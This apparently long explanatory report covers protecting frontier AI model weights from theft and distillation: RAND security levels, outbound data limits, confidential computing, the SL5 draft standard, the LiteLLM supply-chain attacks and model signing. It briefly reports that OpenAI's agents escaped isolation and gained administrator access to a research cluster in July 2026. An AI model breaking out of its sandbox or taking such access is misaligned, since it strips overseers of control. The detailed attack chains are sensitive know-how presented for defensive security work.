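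Some details in the advisory should be treated with caution. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek may have used them later, but it is very unlikely to have done so in the period the agencies give. The mistake doesn't refute the main charge, which fits what the American companies had reported in February.

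China's foreign ministry called the advisory "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). The commerce ministry responded that distillation is a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, that American companies have distilled Chinese models, and that the United States wants to suppress competition (Xinhua, 2026, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*). It threatened countermeasures but also offered talks. Earlier, in July, it had said that some Chinese models came out very soon after their American counterparts and that Chinese companies had long done their own basic research (Xinhua, 2026, *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms*).

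The two governments are partly addressing different issues. The American agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate and object to secret, large-scale use that breaks a company's terms. The ministry defended the technique without addressing the fake accounts. Its comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under a licence that permits almost any use. The point about release dates is better. A company can't train on a model that doesn't exist yet, so if a Chinese model appears at almost the same time as an American one of similar ability, its makers must have done much of the work themselves or learned from older models.

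Distillation is cheaper and less risky than theft, but it produces an imitation. The copier needs a good model to begin with and can't collect answers that the company's safeguards block. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in a memo quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that models built on such "fragile foundations" may become unreliable as companies get better at preventing distillation. If he is right, better defences against distillation will make theft more attractive, since a stolen model works as its owner built it.

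### What a thief gains in a few months

The main reason to worry about those months is hacking. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 partly because it could turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic has an interest in impressive results, but UK AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing in 2023.

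A separate Epoch AI article on Mythos distinguishes finding flaws from building exploits, and says that building exploits is harder to automate than a bug count suggests. The distinction explains some confusing headlines. Sivesind meant that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs. CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February model, at hacking more broadly.

The open models caught up further in September. The House committees report that an American AI developer found Z.ai's newest model, presumably GLM-5.3, could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. Someone who had stolen Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it would have had about five months before a similar ability became free. That is longer than the 105 days between Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue and NotPetya, a period in which two worms spread around the world.

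A thief with continuing access would gain even more, because each new model renews the lead. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on a test of exploit building, while Anthropic's later Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

Attackers don't need the best model to do damage. The House committees describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. Public reports say the attacker used a freely available hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Against victims with ordinary weaknesses, a stolen frontier model might have made little difference. It would matter most against well-defended targets that free models can't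 yet break into, which are the ones states care about.

Free models greatly reduce the long-term value of a single theft, but not its value in the first months. The reduction is smaller for a model that its owner considers too dangerous to release, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Even then, restricting a model may not achieve much if another company sells something similar. The agencies' advisory states that by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, which was on general sale.

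### What could replace the patch

Stolen weights have no equivalent of Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue. UK AISI notes that once a company publishes its weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor use, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and theft has the same effect for the stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that stolen weights may come without any of the precautions a company would take before publishing a model, and that the thief has no reputation or legal standing to protect.

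An AI company whose weights were stolen could start by warning those at risk, as the NSA did when it privately told Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw. But the NSA could name a specific flaw for one vendor to fix, while the AI company would have to warn governments and the makers of many products about flaws nobody had found yet. Its test results would at least show which kinds of software the model was best at attacking, and which methods worked best, so defenders could decide what to check first.

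Such a warning works only if the company notices the theft and is willing to admit it. OpenAI didn't tell the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its forum. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 20 experts from industry, government and research on what would most improve AI security. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance, and coordinated response plans ranked third for cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers, but neither recommendation depends much on its services. The ranking suggests that many companies would have to improvise after a theft.

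The owner of a stolen hacking model still has the original and can use it to find flaws before the thief does. Anthropic's Project Glasswing already does this with a model that is not known to have been stolen. Its partners include Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Z.ai has also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects alongside GLM-5.3, eWeek reports, so models can find flaws in large numbers. After a theft, the owner would have good reason to give more defenders access, because restricting access would no longer keep the model from the thief, although it would still keep it from everyone else.

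Publishing a fix is risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published in the source code but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Software makers can reduce this risk by publishing a fix and shipping the update at almost the same time, but they can't make a hospital install it. No software update protects against misuse of a model's knowledge in fields such as biology.

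Some defenders use the same capable models that attackers do. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. WannaCry supports the critic, since machines were still unpatched 59 days after the fix was released.

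Cloud providers might be able to trace a stolen model, since a thief without a data centre has to rent computing capacity. The American agencies already want developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records of suspected distillation. Finding a stolen model would be harder, because a provider sees only that a customer has rented 16 chips, as thousands of legitimate customers do, and usually has no right to examine what runs on them. It could compare files with a fingerprint of the stolen weights, but a fingerprint of the exact file stops matching once somebody compresses or retrains the model, which people did to LLaMA within days. The House committees describe the same difficulty with models that companies publish openly, which others adapt and rename until their origin is no longer visible.

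None of this would find a model in a state's own data centre. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a developer loses control of weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious one. Restricting advanced chips would not stop a state from running one copy of a stolen model on 16 chips, but it could limit how many copies the state runs at once.

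Watermarks, hidden marks that identify a model or a particular copy of it, might let a company work out whose copy leaked. The marks in the leaked Mistral and LLaMA files did not slow their spread. A mark that survived retraining would be more useful against a company that secretly built a product on stolen weights, because proof of origin could support a lawsuit or sanctions. Researchers are also trying to make models resist harmful retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as a goal and notes that nobody yet knows how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering. The House committees put the cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's model at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

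The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked a national strategy to deter theft as the top priority. Punishment can deter employees because courts can reach them. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. States are harder to deter, and a government has to know which state to threaten. Ten years after the Shadow Brokers appeared, the United States still hasn't publicly named anyone as responsible.

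## Controls on the weights: copies, access and outbound data

No patch can disable a stolen model, so an AI company has to prevent the theft. A thief has to find a copy of the weights, get permission to read it or break in, avoid being noticed, and move a very large file out. The company can put controls at each of those steps. The fullest public list of these controls is in the appendix to RAND (2024), which describes what a company should have in place at each security level (SL). The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has everything from SL1 to SL3. RAND offers the list as a rough guide to how much protection a set of measures provides, not as a formal standard.

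### Few copies on known servers

Researchers want copies of a model to experiment on, engineers want them for debugging, and every data centre that serves customers needs at least one. A thief can steal the model from whichever copy is least protected. At SL2, RAND recommends that the company keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, and search its network for copies that break the rules. At SL3, it recommends keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, on machines that do no other work. Any new copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

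These rules would have been new to some companies quite recently. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on protecting AI companies from states, said in her conference talk *Security* that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops. She expected that to become rarer.

Keeping fewer copies would have made Schulte's theft harder, since he took the CIA's archives from backups. It would have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, because both companies gave complete copies to outsiders. At SL3, RAND allows no outside service access to the weights, although a developer may rent machines from a cloud provider if no other customer shares them. Anthropic's looser rule, set out in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), requires partners that run its models to have equivalent controls. This lets Anthropic reach customers through other companies'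 services, but each partner is another place someone could steal the weights from.

Old copies need protection too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for the most capable models expects companies to prevent unauthorized copying of a model until they publish it or securely delete it. This expectation also covers a forgotten checkpoint from last year.

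Central storage slows researchers down, because they have to wait for approved machines instead of working wherever they like. It also doesn't protect the weights from someone who gets into one of those machines.

### Encryption and its keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. RAND asks for keys of at least 256 bits from SL2 upwards. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many for anyone to try. The company keeps the keys in a separate system that releases a key only to a person or program that has proved its identity.

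If the weights are encrypted this way, a stranger who downloads them from a storage bucket left open to the public gets a file they can't read. The encryption protects the weights only if the key is stored somewhere else. The Army's open bucket contained private keys along with the data, and the backups that Microsoft's researchers exposed contained passwords and secret keys.

Encrypting the weights takes little computing power, but losing the key means losing the weights. Most organizations therefore keep a way to recover lost keys, which a thief could also use. At SL5, RAND recommends having no recovery route and accepting that a lost key makes the copy permanently unreadable.

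Encrypting stored weights does not protect them while the model is running. An ordinary server must decrypt the weights to compute with them, and anyone who controls that server can then read them from its memory. Storage services also typically decrypt files automatically for any account with permission, so a thief who took over such an account, as the Capital One intruder took over the firewall's role, would receive readable weights without seeing the key.

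### Using a model without reading its files

Peter Williams could download exploits to a portable drive because his job gave him access to the files. At SL3, RAND recommends that even authorized staff lose the ability to read the weights directly, and suggests three ways to let them keep working:

- Staff can use a few functions that the security team has approved. One might accept text and return the model's answer, while others let trusted researchers train the model further.
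- Researchers can run any code they like on a server that holds the weights, but the server lets out only a small amount of data.
- Engineers can work freely in a guarded room whose computers have no outside connections, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

Approved functions are cheap to run but hard to make safe. Even if a function never returns the whole file, someone could reconstruct it from many small answers, so the security team has to consider what thousands of requests could reveal together. The guarded room gives engineers the most freedom but costs more and is difficult to expand. RAND also acknowledges that many existing ways of working fit none of the three options. Popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights. A company that adopts the rule has to rebuild those tools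 or move the people who use them into the room.

Whoever maintains the interface still has more power than its users, so RAND treats any change to the interface's code as sensitive. It also asks for code that does as little as possible and relies on little outside software.

### A second person's approval

From SL3 up, at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and RAND insists that nobody should be able to skip this rule, even through an emergency override. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing a change to the interface and approving it. Otherwise, an intruder who controls several employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from another overnight. At SL5, nobody may work with the system alone.

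Anthropic has described a version it already uses. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires by itself. Anthropic also automatically ends sessions that are inactive or run too long. Automatic expiry addresses the problem of Schulte's open session more directly than a second person's approval does.

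The second signature helps most when an outsider has stolen one employee's account. It is weaker against an employee with a plausible reason for access, because the colleague who signs may approve the request in good faith. Colleagues can also approve requests without reading them, or agree to steal together. The US standards institute NIST suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder, in a passage reprinted in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

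Anthropic acknowledges this limit. It designed its 2025 controls to stop criminals, corporate spies and "basic insiders", meaning employees without access to the systems that process weights. It did not design them to stop people working for a state or anyone who has such access or can request it, so Williams would have been out of scope. According to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), two of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports list similar controls and still exclude state attackers and sophisticated insiders.

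### How many people should have access

RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on servers with limited output, at most 50 use the isolated room, and at most 20 copy the weights. The experts it interviewed disagreed strongly about such caps. Some were sure that a company can't protect its weights unless it cuts access to the low tens of people. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

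The risk of theft grows with the number of people who have access to the weights. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year of stealing them or of losing control of an account to someone who does, the chance of at least one such event in a year is about 2 percent with 20 people, 10 percent with 100 and 63 percent with 1,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but the total risk grows in much the same way for any fixed risk per person.

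The opposing argument is practical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that training a large model takes many teams, so many people have access to the weights. To manage this, Google has a dedicated team that continuously reviews who has access and how they use it, and looks for permissions to remove.

The dispute is partly about what "access" means. A thousand people who can only send questions to a model are less dangerous than twenty who can copy it. RAND likewise says that safer interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. A company with good interfaces could let its researchers use the model while keeping the number of people who can copy the weights very low. If its tools still need the raw files, it has to choose between limiting who can copy the weights and giving researchers the access they need.

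### Records and alarms

Schulte deleted hundreds of log files after copying the CIA's archives. At SL2, RAND recommends that the company record every sensitive action in a log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. At SL4, hardware enforces that rule, for instance through a one-way data connection to a separate network where the logs are kept.

Records help only if someone examines them. At SL3, people check a sample of what goes in and out, and software raises an alert when traffic grows or changes in character. At SL4, every communication has to match one of a few well-understood patterns, and staff investigate anything else. The company also runs software inside the protected area that continually tries to reach the internet, which tests for gaps in the isolation. OpenAI's agents found such a gap in July 2026, through the server that fetched software packages,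 and a continuous test might have found it first.

RAND also mentions decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that no employee has reason to open, placed on a poorly protected server. Anyone who accesses it sets off an alarm. RAND says many experts think decoys don't work, though Anthropic uses some.

These controls need staff. RAND's guideline for SL3 is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company, whichever is larger. For SL4, it is about 100 people. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related jobs.

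Colleagues can notice things that software misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data out. That finding supports giving staff a simple way to report concerns, but it doesn't show how well such reports predict theft, because many employees whose behaviour worries colleagues never steal anything.

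Monitoring fails when nobody understands an alert or follows it up, as happened with Microsoft's 38-terabyte link and the OpenAI agents' first escape. It is also less effective against a person whose job includes actions that would otherwise look suspicious.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to close the gap that ordinary encryption leaves while a model is running. It uses a processor with a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the rest of the computer can't read. RAND describes how it should protect weights:

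1. The sealed area generates the encryption key and never releases it.
2. The company stores the weights encrypted with that key.
3. The sealed area runs only code that the company has checked in advance and signed.
4. That code decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, runs the model and sends out only the answer.

Before receiving sensitive data, the chip can also prove its identity and what software it is running. This step, called attestation, prevents an intruder from substituting a machine that only looks secure.

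If this protection works, even an administrator of the server can't read the weights. That would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The weights would still have been exposed to any approved code that was faulty or malicious, so the protection depends on how well that code is checked.

The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND judged it not yet ready for everyday use on AI chips. Two years later, the experts Gekker and colleagues surveyed ranked it fourth among AI security priorities, which suggests that much of the work remained.

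According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and makers of commercial chips don't promise to withstand a physical attack. Current designs also can't stop a person from combining several permitted operations into one that nobody would have permitted. Chip makers have to fix most of these gaps, and new features take years to reach a product. Until then, a company has to guard the building as if an attacker could open the sealed area.

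### The limit on outbound data

A thief who has got past everything else still has to move the file. An outbound limit restricts how much data can leave in a given time, and the calculation is simple:

time to leave = size of the weights ÷ permitted rate

With outbound data limited to 20 gigabytes a day, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 100 days (2,000 ÷ 20), instead of a few hours over a fast connection. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression can shorten that time considerably. RAND had already advised companies to set their limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, because a partial or less precise copy may still be useful.

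The table applies several limits to a two-terabyte model. The last column shows what happens if the company bases the limit on the full size but the thief needs only a tenth of the model.

| Limit | Time for 2 terabytes | Time for 200 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 gigabytes a day (the example above) | 100 days | 10 days |
| 1 percent of the weights a year (RAND's suggestion for researchers' own code at SL3) | 100 years | 10 years |
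| 5 percent of the weights a year (RAND's example for all connections at SL4) | 20 years | 2 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month (RAND's maximum for an isolated network at SL5) | 40 months | 4 months |

RAND's figures are examples and aren't fully consistent. For a model of this size, the SL5 maximum allows six times as much data a year as the SL4 limit. The two are compatible because the SL4 limit, which still applies at SL5, covers continuous connections, while the SL5 maximum also covers disks that people carry out. RAND also suggests that 50 researchers could each have a gigabyte of output a month. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 30 percent of the model, far more than the 1 percent RAND recommends for the same kind of server.

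The limit helps only if the company notices the theft before the transfer ends, or if the model has lost its value by then. A hundred days would be enough in a typical case, since intruders in Mandiant's 2025 investigations went unnoticed for a median of 14 days. It would not be enough in a typical espionage case, where the median was 122 days. Capital One took 117 days to learn of its loss, and the CIA took 321. If the thief needs only 200 gigabytes, the transfer takes ten days, and a company that took the overall median of 14 days to notice would be too late.

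A company can also calculate the outbound limit from how long it might take to notice an intruder. In Mandiant's cases, intrusions using one stealthy backdoor went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. To keep two terabytes of weights from leaving in that time, the company would have to hold outbound data below about 5 gigabytes a day. If it follows RAND's advice and assumes 200 gigabytes, the limit falls to about half a gigabyte a day.

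These comparisons are slightly too pessimistic in that detection times start when the intruder gets in, and an intruder usually needs some of that time to reach the weights. The transfer may also expose the thief. But the comparisons are also too optimistic, because half of all espionage cases last longer than the median and the figures leave out undiscovered cases.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced limits on the rate of outbound data as one of more than 100 new security controls. It called the limits preliminary, and more unusual and experimental than the other controls. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said it aims to make the limits so low that even a thief who had otherwise seriously compromised its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. It did not publish the rate, so outsiders can't tell how close it has come. The company did report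 an immediate benefit, because the limits made it find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

### Do outbound limits work?

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about this control. Some thought it would be extremely useful for preventing theft and would hardly disturb legitimate work. Others thought it was ineffective and impossible to introduce without severely harming that work.

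How strict a limit on outbound data can be depends on what the server does. A research server may need to send out only a few charts and test scores, so a strict limit would barely interfere with its work. But if a popular chatbot sends 100 million people 1,000 tokens each per day, at about four bytes per token, it sends out 400 gigabytes a day. RAND's example limit of 5 percent of the model's size per year would allow 100 gigabytes a year for a two-terabyte model, and the chatbot would reach that in six hours.

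RAND allows a company to have several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. If the limit applied to each setup separately, the service would need almost 1,500 setups. Compressing the text would make that number several times smaller, but the company would still have to guard hundreds of copies, which defeats the purpose of limiting the number of copies. RAND acknowledges that setting the right threshold needs more research.

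So the supporters are probably right about research and internal use, and the sceptics about very large public services. Thiergart and colleagues say the limit works if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Otherwise, a company needs other controls. To reduce the legitimate outbound data, they suggest moving systems that need a lot of it inside the boundary, sending out summaries instead of full results, and removing the model's written reasoning from answers before they leave.

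Limiting how fast data can leave a network does not stop someone from carrying it out on a disk. Schulte, Martin and Williams all carried or copied material out in ways that such a limit would not have prevented. RAND therefore combines the limit with searches, guards and disabled ports from SL4 upwards.

### Isolation and independent layers

At SL4, RAND calls for the company to keep weights on physically separate machines with a few tightly managed connections to the outside. One of its two options for SL5 is a network with no outside connection. Information rarely leaves this network, and when it does, several people review it first and it travels on devices that hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

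The other is a new kind of hardware security module. Organizations already guard their most sensitive keys with these modules, which can calculate with a key but have no function for revealing it. RAND's version would hold the entire model, run it and allow some further training, but would be physically unable to output the weights. RAND thinks this would be far more robust than anything else it describes, since there would be few settings to get wrong and nobody able to copy the file. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. In 2026, Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked its development eighth in importance.

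The main measures build up as follows.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | On servers only | In a few central places, on dedicated machines | On physically separate machines | On an isolated network or in special modules |
| Access | Relevant staff, with physical security keys | Only through restricted interfaces | Through simple, single-purpose hardware | Outside connections only where customers' use depends on them |
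| Approval | No second person required | Two people for sensitive code, several for a full copy | A 24-hour delay for changes to the interface | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Monitoring | A permanent record of sensitive actions | Checks by staff and automatic alerts | Logs that hardware protects from changes | Frequent physical inspection of every device |
| Outbound limit | None | On some interfaces | On all connections, enforced by hardware | Also on everything people carry out |
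| Independent layers | No number given | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In RAND's last row, a layer counts as independent only if the company believes it would stop a thief even after every other layer had failed completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and if they break one, the company treats that as a failure of the whole system. The required number of layers rises because stronger attackers have more zero-days. An attacker with two zero-days may get through two layers, while one with fifty can lose several along the way and still continue.

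If an attacker had an even chance of breaking each layer, and breaking one didn't make the next easier, the chance of breaking all of them would be 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. The chance is higher when one password opens several layers, as could have happened at the CIA, where staff shared administrator passwords. If a company has eight controls but the same account can switch them all off, it effectively has one layer, because an attacker needs only that account.

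### Why the SL5 standard starts with buildings

In 2024 RAND concluded that no company could yet reach SL5. The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, is trying to change that. It began work in March 2025 with people from AI companies, chip makers, data centre operators and government, and published a first draft of a standard a year later. Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic for their help, but note that those leaders don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

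The draft covers ten families of controls from NIST's general catalogue of security measures and adds requirements for AI companies. It is deliberately incomplete. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It therefore starts with whatever takes longest:

- Buildings need a continuous shell with no gaps, no windows unless safety rules require them, and shielding against the radio signals that computers give off.
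- AI chips need security features that their makers have to plan while designing the chip.
- Staff need vetting in five tiers according to what they can reach, and only people in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, always in pairs.

A company can change a password rule quickly, but it can't easily add a shielded shell to a finished data centre. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* forecasts that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, without a special effort SL5 will probably arrive too late, after AI has begun to automate AI research.

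The draft centres on a "weight enclave", a group of machines in one building that hold the weights, inside a larger network with no outside connections. The enclave runs only tested and signed code, and nobody may write programs inside it interactively. Hardware limits what can leave the enclave. Researchers, and AI models that do research, run their experiments in the larger network, where the rules are looser. This design addresses the CIA's mistake of protecting its development network less than its main one, without making every experiment wait for approval.

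The drawbacks are considerable. Enclaves in different cities can't connect directly, and anything above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted disks. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to stop doing so or find a very different method. Thiergart and colleagues list this among their open questions and ask for evidence that long-distance connections could be made safe enough.

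Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that government clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens, and that dividing information as strictly as the government does would reduce productivity too much. The draft's five tiers are a private substitute for the government system. The draft describes them as the strongest that companies can realistically manage alone, but expresses doubt that they would be enough against a state and says government help may be necessary.

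Thiergart also asked in that talk whether a company could offer a model to customers at all under SL5. The draft's network has no publicly accessible part, so customers could not use a model inside it over the internet. The draft is meant for a company whose best model earns more by doing research internally than by serving customers. A company that still depends on subscriptions would have to sell access to a less protected model, or wait for someone to build the hardware module that RAND proposed.

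## Protecting the files, keys and suppliers around the weights

Even a well-guarded weight enclave runs code that engineers wrote elsewhere, accepts credentials from other systems and relies on outside software. An attacker who controls one of these may reach the weights without attacking the enclave directly. Many artifacts (other files valuable for building or running a model) are also worth stealing for their own sake.

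| Target | What a thief gains | How it could lead to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Code for training and running models | Methods that a competitor can copy | The code may show how internal systems work and where they are weak. |
| Checkpoints | A late one may be almost as good as the finished model | A checkpoint is itself a copy of the weights, perhaps on a less protected machine. |
| Credentials | Free use of the owner's accounts | Storage may release files to anyone who presents the right one. |
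| Build systems | Credentials for publishing software | An intruder can add code to programs that the company trusts with its weights. |
| Contractors | Knowledge of several customers' plans and methods | A contractor's staff may have accounts on a customer's systems. |

The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could attack a company through its software supply chain, the outside programs its own software depends on. They rated tampering with hardware much harder for amateurs because it requires physical access or connections to a manufacturer.

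### From a security scanner to Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services.

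The attack began two suppliers away from Mercor. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) covers the first step, and LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain the next three:

1. A criminal group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems.
2. LiteLLM's build system, which tests the code and packages each release, automatically installed the compromised scanner.
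3. The scanner ran in the same environment as the other steps, so it could read the long-lived credentials that LiteLLM used to publish releases.
4. On March 24 the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python software.
5. Those versions collected credentials from the computers that installed them, and an intruder then downloaded data from Mercor.

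Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that the intruder got in through LiteLLM, though it wrongly calls it a code scanning tool. PyPI blocked the malicious versions after about 40 minutes, but the intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between March 24 and March 30. Removing a malicious package prevents new infections but doesn't invalidate the credentials it has already stolen.

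Krebs on Security (2026) reports that TeamPCP put malicious code into hundreds of open-source tools and used developers' stolen credentials to spread it further. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the LiteLLM attack alone affected 2,500 organizations, but it cautioned, according to SC Media, that the figure is a reconstruction that others still need to verify.

LiteLLM could have prevented step 2 by pinning the scanner, which means naming one exact version to install instead of accepting whatever is newest. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university notice, relays LiteLLM's statement that the attack did not affect customers who ran its official ready-made package, because that package pinned its components.

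### One attacker with two approvals

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the new build system had isolated environments and stronger checks. On October 21, an attacker used the new system to publish another malicious version.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM put in a public code repository on May 27. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff quickly noticed the mistake, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. An attacker used it on October 10, 136 days after the leak. The tool held a token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account and had no limits on what it could do there. The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens.

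At LiteLLM, an engineer normally starts a release, and a special account locked to a device in the company's office approves it. The company had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker had stolen tokens for two accounts and could pass two-party authorization alone, starting the release with one token and approving it with the other.

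The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack either. Wang acknowledges that the attacker could have used the owner's token to switch the rule off, though someone would have been more likely to notice.

The copies on PyPI were available for about an hour and three quarters. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably much lower, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

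Users who waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided both the March and the October attack. Dholakia and Jaff planned such a waiting period for the packages LiteLLM itself uses. But waiting also delays security patches, and it works only if somebody else discovers the malicious code first. A company can exempt urgent patches, but an attacker can then bypass the delay by describing a malicious release as an urgent patch.

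### How to sign a model

A model passes through several hands between training and use. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, points out that the team that trains a model is generally not the one that puts it into service. Anyone who can alter the files on the way can change what the model does. A digital signature lets the second team detect such a change:

1. The training team runs each file through a hash function, which calculates a short fingerprint of its contents. Changing even one weight produces a completely different fingerprint.
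2. The team lists the fingerprints and signs the list with a private key.
3. Before loading the model, the second team's software calculates the fingerprints again and uses the matching public key to check the signature.
4. If a fingerprint has changed or the signature is not from the expected signer, the software doesn't load the model.

A computer that reads two gigabytes a second can check the fingerprint of a two-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. It has to check the copy it is about to load, because an intruder could replace the file after an earlier check.

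Google (2023) argued that developers should sign models as they sign other software. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, April 2025) announced a free OpenSSF tool that can sign models of any format or size. It works with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person checking a model must state which identity they expect. A check that accepts any signer is almost useless, because an impostor can produce a valid signature under another name.

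Some model download sites have started using signatures. The security company HiddenLayer, which helps lead the signing project, names NVIDIA's NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF describes work at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. There seems to be no public count of how many models are signed, or of how many users check a signature before loading a model. The second number matters more, because signatures only protect users if someone checks them. OpenSSF thanks contributors including Google, NVIDIA, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Intel, but helping to write a tool doesn't show that a company uses it on its own frontier models.

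### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since someone with access to the signing key or the signer's account signed them. If an intruder had used Microsoft's 38-terabyte sharing link to replace a signed model, anyone who checked the signature would have noticed.

A signature doesn't prove that the model was safe when the team signed it. If someone had already tampered with the training data, the signature would still be valid. *Position*, a paper on supply-chain risks in machine learning, lists dangers including poisoned data, vulnerable training software and attackers who replace a model with malware. Of these, a signature on the finished files detects only the replacement. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition, also aims for tamper-proof records of information about a model. Such records could show who vouched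 for the training data, though that person could still be wrong.

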